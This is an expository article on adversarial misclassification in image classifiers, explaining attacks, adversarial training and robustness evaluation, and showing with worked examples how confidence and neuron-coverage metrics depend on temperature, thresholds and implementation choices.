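# Confidence and neuron-activation measures of adversarial misclassification in neural networks

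## Adversarial errors and the three uses of a diagnostic

A neural network classifier sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed list of classes, using numerical parameters learned from labelled examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a classifier misclassify it. The change is often too small for a person to notice, and the classifier often gives its wrong answer with high confidence.

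Researchers who study such errors usually record other measures too, such as how much confidence the network placed in the wrong class (wrong-class confidence) or how widely a set of inputs exercised its internal units (neuron coverage). Guo, Bao and colleagues (2021), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness*, included both kinds of measure in a list of 23 metrics and presented them as indications of robustness, meaning a model's ability to keep giving right answers under attack. Whether they indicate robustness is an empirical question.

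### A small classifier, layer by layer

Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, used a network small enough to describe in full. Its inputs come from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, so the network receives 784 numbers, each between 0 and 1.

Each layer of the network computes new numbers from those of the layer before. The unit that computes one such number is a neuron. It multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds the products and, in this network, replaces any negative total with zero. The resulting number is the neuron's activation for that image. The first layer applies 32 filters, each 3 by 3 pixels, across the whole image, which gives 32 × 28 × 28 = 25,088 activations. The network then keeps only the largest activation in each 2-by-2 block, applies a second layer of 64 filters, and shrinks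 the result again to 3,136 numbers. A final layer combines these into ten raw scores, called logits, one for each class. The network predicts the class with the highest logit.

A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit of class i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

where the sum runs over all ten classes. Suppose the logits are 5 for "shirt", 3 for "coat" and 0 for the other eight classes. Softmax then gives "shirt" a probability of about 84% and "coat" about 11%. The 84% is the network's confidence in "shirt". It need not match how often the network is right.

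### Small changes, large effects

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the usual definition. If a classifier correctly assigns an image x to class c, a second valid image z is an adversarial example when the classifier's top class for z is not c and the distance between x and z is at most ε, the perturbation limit. Under the most common distance, ℓ∞, ε limits the change to any single pixel; under ℓ2, it limits the straight-line length of the whole change. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST lets every pixel change by up to a tenth of the range from black to white. The limit has to be small enough that a shirt still looks like a shirt, because otherwise the classifier's new answer might be correct.

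In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that such small changes can matter so much because their effects add up across pixels. Suppose a neuron computes a weighted sum of all 784 pixels in an image, with weights of average size m. An attacker who shifts each pixel by 0.1 in the direction that raises the neuron's total will raise it by 0.1 × 784 × m, or 78.4m. Under the same limit per pixel, the total effect is larger for larger images.

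Three attacks recur throughout the literature. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same paper, maximises a straight-line approximation of the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. It calculates once how the loss changes with each pixel, then changes every pixel by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) maximises the loss itself in many smaller steps, and returns the image to the permitted range whenever a step goes beyond it. The loss is normally cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the predicted probability of the correct class, so PGD lowers confidence in that class.

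The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change to the input that causes an error. It minimises the size of the change plus a penalty that compares the correct class's logit with the highest logit among the other classes.

An attack's aim affects what researchers later measure on its adversarial examples. PGD keeps lowering confidence in the correct class after the network's prediction has changed, while an attack designed to find the smallest perturbation tends to stop soon after that point. Two sets of adversarial examples made for the same network can therefore differ considerably in confidence.

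### Adversarial training

The best-established defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the network to classify them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues weighted clean images and FGSM examples equally, and regenerated the FGSM examples as the network changed. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

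Durgule did the same with 20-step PGD, training one copy of the clothing classifier at a limit of 0.1 and another at 0.2. The accuracies below are for the 10,000 test images, with three random starts of the attack per image.

| Training | Clean images | PGD, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

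The ordinary network misclassified every test image under attack. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by six or seven points and made the network much more resistant, but the copy trained at a perturbation limit of 0.1 lost nearly all of that resistance at 0.2. A claim that one model is more robust than another is therefore incomplete without the limit. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) examines how comparisons between models change as the limit increases.

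### Measuring robustness with attacks

One ISO definition of robustness is the degree to which a system maintains its performance "under any circumstances" (quoted in Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*). Work on adversarial examples defines it more narrowly. For one input, robustness is the size of the smallest change that produces an error, which *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) calls the minimum adversarial distortion. For a model, the usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every permitted change.

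Nobody can check every permitted change to a realistic image. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, note that calculating robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard (in practice, intractable as problems grow) even for networks with a single layer. Researchers therefore run attacks and count the inputs the network still classifies correctly. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but an attack may fail only because it is too weak, so the measured figure is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

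A model's reported robust accuracy can be much higher than its accuracy under a stronger attack. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and ran it on 49 published models with deterministic defences. Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the reported robust accuracy for 48 of them, and more than ten points lower for 13. One model fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%.

High confidence was part of the problem. Some networks produce such large logits that the probability of the correct class rounds to 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy, which PGD follows, then rounds to zero and the attack stalls. This is one form of gradient masking, in which a network's gradients give an attack no useful direction even though adversarial examples exist. One such network still classified 79.67% of images correctly under an improved PGD using cross-entropy, but only 40.22% under the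 full AutoAttack. Simply dividing all the logits by a constant made PGD far more effective, without changing any of the network's answers. In the clothing example, dividing by 10 would cut confidence in "shirt" from 84% to 15%, but the network would still answer "shirt".

AutoAttack guards against such failures by combining four different attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss unaffected by the scale of the logits. The third looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and the fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, applies this test with fixed limits on how much an image can be changed. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the ℓ∞ limit is 8/255, or eight steps on the usual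 255-step brightness scale. RobustBench excludes designs that tend to defeat standard attacks without adding real robustness, such as classifiers with random components, and it accepts lower robustness figures from attacks tailored to a particular model.

This remains the standard arrangement, as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) confirms. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard's four tracks. The 98 models on the main CIFAR-10 track averaged 53.44% robust accuracy. The best reached 75.28%, with 93.6% accuracy on clean images, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. An ordinarily trained network on the RobustBench list has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy.

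The bound is probably not very loose now for models that meet the entry rules, provided the full test is run. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a reduced version, with one attack left out and 40 steps instead of 100, and obtained accuracies about 0.5% above the leaderboard's. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, which scores an attack by how close its changes come to the smallest that any tested attack has found, though even smaller ones may exist.

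Certification gives a lower limit on a network's accuracy under adversarial changes, while attacks give an upper limit. A verifier, a program that proves properties of a network, establishes for some inputs that no permitted change can cause an error. The share of such inputs is the certified accuracy, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that accuracy under AutoAttack can never fall below it. The two figures are sometimes close. For one MNIST model, Croce and Hein report a proved minimum of 93.32% and an AutoAttack result of 93.96%, so the true accuracy lies within that narrow range. For most large models, certificates are much weaker.

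### Estimates that need no attack

A different approach uses a limit on how steeply the network's scores can change. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest amount by which its output can change per unit of distance between inputs. Suppose the top two logits differ by 2, and this difference has a Lipschitz constant of 40. Then no input change smaller than 2/40 = 0.05 can make the second class overtake the first. Weng and colleagues prove more generally that no change smaller than the smallest such ratio across all rival classes can alter the predicted class.

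The constant is hard to find because the steepest point near an image could be anywhere in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The CLEVER score estimates it by sampling. The procedure measures the slope at 1,024 random points around the image, keeps the largest value, and does this 500 times. It then fits a distribution from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to the 500 values and takes the upper end of that distribution as the constant. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) treats CLEVER as the example of this approach.

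The CLEVER score does not depend on the choice of attack, but it estimates a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example without guaranteeing it. In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) raised this objection and showed that gradient masking can make the score too high, just as it can make attacks fail. In the original experiments on Inception-v3, a large image classifier, the Carlini–Wagner attack found adversarial examples closer than the CLEVER distance for up to 25% of the images, though usually only slightly closer. On two other large networks, it did so for at most 4%. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) partly answers Goodfellow by adapting the score to networks that mask gradients through non-differentiable input transformations. This deals with one cause of masking, but the score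 is still an estimate.

### Describing, ranking and detecting

Confidence and activation measures indicate robustness less directly than CLEVER does, because neither is designed to estimate the distance to an error. They may still be useful, and researchers apply them for three purposes.

Description is the least demanding of the three uses. If a network calls an altered shirt a coat with 97% confidence, that number describes the error and only has to be calculated correctly. To rank many models, the measure has to place the more robust ones above the less robust ones, with robust accuracy under strong attacks as the reference. To detect adversarial inputs to a single model in operation, the measure has to differ enough between adversarial and clean inputs that a threshold catches the adversarial ones without rejecting too many clean ones.

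Success at one of these uses is little evidence of success at the others, as the early MNIST results of Goodfellow and colleagues show. Under FGSM at a limit of 0.25, a shallow classifier got 99.9% of the images wrong, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A deeper network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The adversarially trained version of the deeper network got 17.9% wrong, and its confidence in those errors averaged 81.4%. Each average accurately describes its network's errors, but anyone who took low wrong-class confidence as a sign of robustness would have picked the shallow classifier, the least robust of the three. Of the two deeper networks, the more robust one did have lower confidence in its errors, so the measure may work better among similar models. Results from three networks and a one-step attack are not enough to establish how often it fails.

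Durgule found something similar in measures taken during a PGD attack. After attacks at a limit of 0.1, the two adversarially trained clothing classifiers had similar average losses, 0.388 and 0.440, although their robust accuracies at 0.2 were 8.35% and 68.24%. This comparison is limited because the two models are about equally robust at 0.1. Stronger evidence comes from the agreement between successive gradients at the start of the attack, which averaged 0.758 for one model and 0.198 for the other despite their nearly equal robust accuracy at 0.1. Gradient agreement describes the attack's path and would be a misleading way to rank models by robustness. The evidence comes from one small architecture and one dataset.

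A detector can also work well when the classifier it protects is not robust. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that even simple detectors catch AutoAttack's images almost perfectly at the standard perturbation limit of 8/255. Adding such a detector to a classifier with a robust accuracy of zero would leave that accuracy at zero. However, AutoAttack is designed to fool only the classifier, so an attacker who knew about the detector might do much better.

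## How wrong-class confidence and neuron coverage are calculated

Confidence measures use only a classifier's output probabilities, while coverage measures use the activations of earlier layers. Researchers calculate wrong-class confidence only over successful adversarial examples, but they can calculate coverage over any set of inputs.

### Confidence in the wrong class and the true class

Suppose an attack produces m adversarial examples that a network misclassifies. Write x′ᵢ for one of these examples, yᵢ for its correct class, wᵢ for the wrong class that the network predicts, and p(c | x) for the softmax probability of class c on input x. Three averages then describe the errors:

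ACAC = (1/m) Σᵢ p(wᵢ | x′ᵢ)

ACTC = (1/m) Σᵢ p(yᵢ | x′ᵢ)

NTE = (1/m) Σᵢ [ p(wᵢ | x′ᵢ) − max p(c | x′ᵢ) over all c ≠ wᵢ ]

The average confidence of adversarial class (ACAC) measures wrong-class confidence. The average confidence of true class (ACTC) measures the probability that remains on the correct class. Noise tolerance estimation (NTE) is the gap in probability between the wrong class and the next most probable class.

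The predicted class always has the highest probability, so with K classes ACAC lies between 1/K and 1. The true class's probability can at most equal the predicted class's, so ACTC lies between 0 and 0.5. NTE lies between 0 and 1.

The testing platform DEEPSEC popularised ACAC. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual interpretation, which is that a high-quality network should have low ACAC and high ACTC. When such a network makes a mistake, it should have low confidence in the wrong answer and still give the right answer a fair share of the probability.

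NTE began as a property of adversarial examples. *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks* (2018) describes an attack that maximises this gap between the probabilities of the wrong class and the next class, so that the network still misclassifies the altered image after ordinary processing. In its illustration, a network labels two altered images "ship", each with a probability of 0.6, but the gap is larger for one of them. After JPEG compression, the network still labels that image "ship", with a probability of 0.5, but it labels the other "dog", with a probability of 0.52 compared with 0.36 for "ship". Wrong-class confidence was the same for both images before compression, so it could not have predicted which one would keep the label "ship".

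Yang and colleagues use NTE in this sense, taking a large value as a sign that an adversarial example is durable. Guo and colleagues instead take a higher NTE as a sign that the model is more vulnerable. Comparing models this way makes sense only if the attack is the same for each, because the attack's objective also affects the gap.

All three averages exclude inputs on which the attack failed. An attack that fools a network on one image in a thousand can therefore have the same ACAC as one that fools it every time. Yang and colleagues report the share of misclassified examples as a separate measure.

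### A worked confidence example

For example, a network that sorts images into shirts, coats and bags might output the logits (4, 1, 0) for a clean image of a shirt. Their exponentials are 54.60, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 58.32, so the probability of "shirt" is 54.60 / 58.32, or about 0.94.

An attack then changes the logits to (1.5, 2.5, 0). The exponentials become 4.48, 12.18 and 1, with a sum of 17.66.

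| Class | Clean image | Adversarial image |
|---|---|---|
| Shirt (true) | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| Coat (predicted under attack) | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| Bag | 0.02 | 0.06 |

True-class confidence has fallen from 0.94 to 0.25. Wrong-class confidence is 0.69, and NTE is 0.69 − 0.25 = 0.44. Because there is only one adversarial example, these values are also the averages.

NTE equals ACAC minus ACTC here only because "shirt" is the runner-up. If the attack had produced the logits (0, 2.5, 1.5), ACAC would still be 0.69 and NTE 0.44, but "bag" would be the runner-up and ACTC would be 0.06.

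Anyone implementing NTE from Guo and colleagues' paper should follow the description, not the printed formula. The formula uses the class the network predicts for the clean image, which would give 0.25 − 0.69 = −0.44 in this example.

### Neuron coverage

Software engineers use code coverage to judge how thorough a set of tests is. The simplest version is the share of a program's lines that run at least once during testing. Tests cannot reveal a fault in a line they never run. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) cites a standard that requires 100% statement coverage for the two most critical levels of software.

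In *DeepXplore*, Pei and colleagues (2017) proposed neuron coverage (NC) as the equivalent of code coverage for neural networks. Code coverage is of little use for these networks because almost every input runs the same code and only the numbers differ. The magazine version of *DeepXplore* reports that, for most of the networks tested, a single random input ran 100% of the code while activating fewer than 10% of the neurons.

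They argue for counting neurons because each one tends to detect its own feature, so an inactive neuron represents a learned rule that nobody has tested. In their example, a network that tells faces from cars has one neuron for noses and another for the colour red. Few test pictures contain a red nose, so testers might never discover that the network mistakes a clown for a car. The example also shows a limit of NC, which would count both neurons as covered after tests with an ordinary face and a red car, even though no single test had activated both.

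For a set of inputs T, a set of neurons N and a threshold t,

NC(T, t) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x ∈ T}| / |N|,

where out(n, x) is the activation of neuron n on input x and the vertical bars count the members of a set. NC runs from 0 to 1. A high value is supposed to mean that the inputs have exercised much of the network, so NC is in the first place a score for a test set.

The correct condition in this formula is "for at least one x", but some papers print "for all x". Under "for all", adding a test could never raise coverage, which would defeat the purpose of the measure. The error goes back to the original paper, even though its text says that one input is enough. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) repeat it in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, and it also appears in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image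 Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025). Yang and colleagues print the formula correctly. *Identifying phase transitions in physical systems with neural networks* (2024) also uses "at least one" and notes that definitions vary slightly across the literature.

### A worked coverage example

Four neurons produce these activations on a clean image and on its adversarial version. The threshold is 0.5.

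| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Adversarial | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |

The clean image activates neurons 1 and 3, and the adversarial image activates neurons 2 and 3. Each image alone covers 2 of the 4 neurons, and together they cover 3. The misprinted formula would give 1 of 4, since only neuron 3 is active for both images. Two inputs can therefore have the same coverage while activating different neurons.

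Pei and colleagues found the same thing in a real network, LeNet-5, a small classifier of handwritten digits in which they counted 268 neurons. They compared pairs of images. When both images showed the same digit, each activated 84.1 neurons on average, and the two had an average of 74.2 in common. When the digits differed, each image activated 83.6 neurons on average, but the two had only 45.9 in common. A single image therefore covers about 31% of the network in either case, while a pair covers about 35% if the digits match and 45% if they differ.

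### Finer criteria from DeepGauge

NC treats a neuron as covered once its activation passes the threshold, whether it reaches 0.51 or 5. Ma and colleagues wanted to know which parts of a neuron's range a test set reached, so they ran the whole training set through the network and recorded each neuron's lowest and highest outputs, lowₙ and highₙ. They called the interval between these values the neuron's major function region, and everything outside it the corner-case region. A full distribution of outputs would have been more informative, but would have taken too much computation for large networks.

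k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) divides each neuron's training range into k equal sections and counts the sections that at least one input reaches:

KMNC(T, k) = Σₙ (number of sections of neuron n that T reaches) / (k × |N|).

Two further criteria count departures from the training range. Let U be the number of neurons that at least one input drives above highₙ, and L the number that at least one input drives below lowₙ. Then neuron boundary coverage (NBC) and strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) are

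NBC(T) = (U + L) / (2 × |N|)

SNAC(T) = U / |N|.

All three can in principle range from 0 to 1, but NBC may have a lower maximum in practice. Many networks replace a neuron's negative totals with zero, so if some training image left the neuron at zero, no input can make its output lower. If that were true of every neuron, NBC could not exceed 0.5.

Top-k neuron coverage (TKNC) needs neither a threshold nor a training range. It compares each neuron with the others in its layer, and counts those that are among the k most active on at least one input:

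TKNC(T, k) = |⋃ₓ ⋃ₗ topₖ(x, l)| / |N|,

where topₖ(x, l) is the set of the k most active neurons in layer l on input x. Ma and colleagues argued that the most active neurons characterise what a network is doing, so a thorough test set should bring many different neurons to the top.

They also counted distinct patterns, or combinations of top-k neurons across all layers. In large networks this count soon stops being informative. For VGG-19, an image classifier with 16,168 neurons by their count, 5,000 test images produced 4,999 patterns even at k = 1, so the result mostly reflected the number of images.

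Researchers disagree about whether high coverage is desirable. Ma and colleagues consider it a merit of the test set, which then has a better chance of exposing faults, and they supported this by measuring coverage with adversarial examples added. Guo and colleagues agree that a good test set should score high on KMNC, but they interpret high NBC and SNAC as a weakness of the model, which has met many unexpected inputs and "cannot handle them well". Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, suggest that developers choosing between models for the same task could favour the one with high coverage on most of the metrics they list, which include NBC and SNAC. If two models differed only in SNAC, this approach would favour the one with the higher score, contrary to Guo's interpretation.

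The definitions do not support either way of choosing a model. U and L record that an activation left its training range, but the formulas do not depend on whether the network's answer was right. Usman and colleagues say NBC and SNAC are low on their standard test sets because the test images closely resemble the training images. That explanation is about the data, so it would apply to a fragile network as well as a robust one.

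### Neuron sensitivity

Coverage pools all the inputs in a set. Neuron sensitivity instead compares each clean input with its own adversarial version. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, define it for neuron n over M pairs (xᵢ, x′ᵢ) as

σ(n) = (1/M) Σᵢ (1/d) ‖n(xᵢ) − n(x′ᵢ)‖₁.

Here n(x) is the neuron's output, which may consist of d numbers, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences. A rise of 0.5 on one pair and a fall of 0.5 on another therefore average to 0.5 rather than cancelling out. The measure has a minimum of 0 but no general maximum, because it is in the units of the neuron's own output.

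A robust network should represent a clean image and its adversarial version similarly, so its neurons should have low sensitivity. Zhang and colleagues rank the neurons in each layer by sensitivity and call the top k the sensitive neurons. Guo and colleagues report the mean sensitivity for each layer.

*One Neuron to Fool Them All* (2020) defines neuron sensitivity differently, as the smallest change to a neuron's output that would make the network misclassify the input, with everything before that neuron unchanged. On this definition, a larger number means a less sensitive neuron. The same neuron may rank as highly sensitive on Zhang's definition and insensitive on this one, for example if an attack moves its output by 0.7 but the output would have to move by 5 to change the network's classification. From here on, "neuron sensitivity" refers to Zhang's measure.

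### The same four neurons under every criterion

To see how these measures differ, suppose the four neurons in the earlier example form one layer, and that on the training set neuron 2's activation ranged from 0 to 0.7 while the others' ranged from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Clean image | Adversarial image | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 0.5 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| KMNC, k = 4 | 4 of 16 | 3 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
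| NBC | 0 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| SNAC | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| TKNC, k = 1 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The attack raises neuron 2 from 0.1 to 0.8, above its training maximum. This out-of-range output raises NBC and SNAC but lowers KMNC, because it falls in none of KMNC's sections.

For this one pair, the four neurons have sensitivities of 0.6, 0.7, 0 and 0. These values show which neurons changed and by how much, even though NC for the single image is the same before and after the attack.

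### Thresholds and scaling

The formulas leave several decisions to whoever writes the software, most obviously the threshold. Pei and colleagues used 0, 0.25 and 0.75 in different experiments. Usman and colleagues measured NC at four thresholds, using the standard MNIST test images on two digit classifiers and the CIFAR-10 test images on a larger network, ResNet20.

| Threshold | LeNet-1 (MNIST) | LeNet-5 (MNIST) | ResNet20 (CIFAR-10) |
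|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 96.12% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 61.9% | 85.66% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 30.95% | 74.03% | 99.16% |
| 0.75 | 23.81% | 67.05% | 13.99% |

ResNet20 has the highest coverage of the three networks at a threshold of 0.5 but the lowest at 0.75. LeNet-1 has 100% coverage at a threshold of 0, so more tests could not raise its score. *FakeSpotter* (2019), which uses neuron activity to recognise AI-generated faces, calls a single threshold for the whole network too rough and instead sets each layer's threshold to that layer's average output on training inputs.

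Coverage can also depend on whether a neuron's output must exceed the threshold or only reach it. *Fuzzing the brain* (2025), a paper on safety tests for machine-learning models that control neurostimulation, counts a neuron as active when its output is at least the threshold. With a threshold of 0 and neurons that never output negative numbers, that rule would count every neuron as active on every input, so neuron 4 in the example would count as covered even though it outputs 0 both times.

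Outputs in one layer may be much larger than in another, so some researchers rescale them before they apply the threshold. Pei and colleagues did so for networks whose intermediate layers have a different range from the final ones, using

scaled output = (out − min) / (max − min),

where min and max are the lowest and highest outputs in the same layer. Harel-Canada and colleagues build this scaling into their definition of NC.

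After scaling, whether a neuron counts as active depends on the other outputs in its layer. On the clean image in the example, the highest output is 0.9 and the lowest is 0, so neuron 3 scales to 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.67. On the adversarial image the highest output is 0.8, so neuron 3 scales to 0.75. At a threshold of 0.7, it changes from inactive to active, although its unscaled output is 0.6 on both images. Together the two images cover 3 of 4 neurons, compared with 2 of 4 without scaling. Scaling also gives the most active neuron in a layer a value of 1, however weak its actual output, unless all the outputs are equal.

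### Which units count as neurons

In a convolutional layer, the outputs of one filter across the whole image form a channel. The definition of NC does not specify whether a neuron is a whole channel or a single output. The first layer of the clothing classifier described earlier has 32 filters and 25,088 outputs, so it contains either 32 neurons or 25,088.

Some papers count each channel as one neuron, while others count each of its outputs separately. Zhang and colleagues treat a channel as one neuron and average the changes across its positions, which is why their formula divides by d. Pei and colleagues counted 1,560 neurons in each of two networks that steer a car from camera images. Harel-Canada and colleagues counted 82,669, or 53 times as many, in driving networks taken from that study. The most likely explanation is that Pei and colleagues counted channels and Harel-Canada and colleagues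 counted outputs.

Counting each channel as one neuron also requires a rule for reducing its many outputs to one value. Suppose a channel has 28 by 28 positions, and one output is 0.9 while the other 783 are 0. The mean is about 0.001 and the maximum is 0.9, so at a threshold of 0.5 the channel counts as active if the rule uses the maximum but not if it uses the mean. If each output is counted as a separate neuron instead, 1 neuron in 784 is active.

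Neuron coverage also depends on which layers are counted. Pei and colleagues found that some neurons were very hard to activate in fully connected layers, where every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer. They excluded those layers when timing how quickly their software could reach 100% coverage, so the 100% figure for the image and driving networks does not cover the whole network. The definitions of Usman and colleagues exclude the first and last layers, whereas Harel-Canada and colleagues include the output neuron in their worked example.

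### Sections, ranges and sample size

KMNC depends heavily on k, the number of sections per neuron. Usman and colleagues report 95.0% for LeNet-1 with 10 sections and 60.23% with 1,000. Ma and colleagues used 1,000 and 10,000, and Guo and colleagues used 100. When k is large, the number of test inputs limits coverage, because each input can reach only one section per neuron. The 5,000 ImageNet images that Ma and colleagues ran could reach at most half of 10,000 sections, so their result of 22.8% for the large network ResNet-50 is out of a possible 50%.

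Increasing k cannot lower top-k neuron coverage (TKNC), because a neuron among the ten most active in its layer is also among the thousand most active. In LeNet-1, Ma and colleagues found that coverage rose from 61.5% at k = 1 to 92.3% at k = 3. Usman and colleagues report that it fell from 88.57% at k = 10 to 1.0% at k = 1,000. This is impossible under the definition, so their software must have calculated something other than TKNC.

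NBC and SNAC depend on where the training range ends. Ma and colleagues tried widening the range at both ends by half a standard deviation of the neuron's output, and then by a whole one. On the ordinary MNIST test set, NBC for LeNet-1 fell from 43.3% to 17.3% and then to 8.7%, while SNAC fell from 38.5% to 23.1% and then to 17.3%. Using only part of the training set to find the range can only narrow it or leave it unchanged, so more test inputs may fall outside it. Usman and colleagues' tool lets users choose how many training inputs to use.

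Larger test sets also tend to have higher coverage, because adding inputs never lowers it. At a threshold of 0.75, Pei and colleagues measured 25.7% coverage for LeNet-5 with ten random images and 83.6% with all 10,000 test images. A comparison between clean and adversarial inputs therefore needs sets of equal size.

These choices may explain why results for the same architecture differ widely between papers. For LeNet-1 on the full MNIST test set with a threshold of 0.75, Pei and colleagues report an NC of 57.7%, while Usman and colleagues report 23.81%. For SNAC on the same test set, Ma and colleagues report 38.5%, while Usman and colleagues report 0.87%. Training may account for part of the gap, since the LeNet-1 that Pei and colleagues used classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 90.6% for the one that Usman and colleagues used. Coverage figures from different papers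 are therefore comparable only if the software, settings and number of inputs match.

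## What can be proved about the measures from their definitions

Two networks that give the same answer to every possible input have the same adversarial examples, so they are equally robust. If a measure can differ between two such networks, its value alone cannot determine how robust a network is. Simple algebra shows that wrong-class confidence and neuron coverage can both differ in this way. Results below without a named source follow directly from the definitions already given.

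A measure that fails the test could still be useful if it tracks robustness among models trained in similar ways. Only experiments can settle whether it does.

### Temperature

Temperature is a positive number T that divides all of a network's logits before softmax:

pᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

Temperature scaling divides the logits by a positive number, which keeps them in the same order, so the network predicts the same class at every temperature. Because this holds for every input, including every altered image within the perturbation limit, changing the temperature doesn't change the set of adversarial examples or the true robust accuracy.

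Confidence does change. If gⱼ is the gap between the highest logit and the logit of another class j, then

confidence = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(−gⱼ/T)).

As the temperature T rises, every term in the sum rises towards 1, so with K classes confidence falls towards 1/K. As T approaches 0, every term falls towards 0 and confidence approaches 1, unless two classes tie for first place. Average confidence over a fixed set of adversarial examples behaves the same way. Whoever sets T can therefore give wrong-class confidence (ACAC) any value between 1/K and 1.

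In the earlier example, where the network mistakes a shirt for a coat, the adversarial logits were 1.5 for "shirt", 2.5 for "coat" and 0 for "bag".

| Temperature | Wrong-class confidence (coat) | True-class confidence (shirt) | NTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.9999 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.04 |

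The network misclassifies the shirt as a coat in every row. Under the usual interpretation, a good network has low confidence in its errors, so the last row would describe a much better network than the first.

The same calculation can reverse a ranking. If model A is more robust than model B and has lower wrong-class confidence, a high enough temperature T on B gives B the lower figure without changing any of its answers. Dividing the final layer's weights and biases by T has the same effect, so the change doesn't require a visible extra step. One remedy would be to set every model's temperature by the same rule, for example so that average confidence on clean images matches accuracy. That would remove the arbitrary choice, but it would not prove that the remaining differences reflect robustness.

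With three or more classes, temperature can change which of two errors in the same network has the higher confidence. For example, one error might have logits (2, 0, 0) and another (1.5, 0, −10). At a temperature of 1, the network's confidence is 0.79 in the first and 0.82 in the second. At 0.5, it is 0.96 in the first and 0.95 in the second, so the order reverses. A detector that flags inputs by their confidence could therefore rank the same two inputs differently at different temperatures.

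*MixedNUTS* (2024) points out that an ordinary classifier's confidence under attack is often close to 1, so lowering the temperature mainly raises its confidence on clean images. In the limit of zero temperature, the gap between the top two probabilities is 1 for every input, whether the classifier is right or wrong, so confidence no longer distinguishes one input from another.

The proof applies to true robustness and a fixed set of adversarial examples. Measured robustness can still change, as it did when dividing the logits made PGD more effective. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that very low or very high temperatures can disrupt an attack's search. If the attack finds different examples, their average confidence may also differ.

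The proof also doesn't apply to temperature during training, which affects the weights the network learns. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification* (2025) reports that training at high temperatures greatly increased robustness to gradient-based attacks. The improvement may be real, but gradient-based attacks alone cannot rule out gradient masking.

### Softmax at limited precision

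Computers store probabilities to a limited number of digits. In *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018) proved two lemmas about how this limit affects confidence as a measure of an adversarial example's strength.

The first lemma is that once the top class's probability is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, raising that class's logit further does not change the confidence. With two classes and 32-bit floating-point numbers, this happens when the top logit is about 17 higher than the other.

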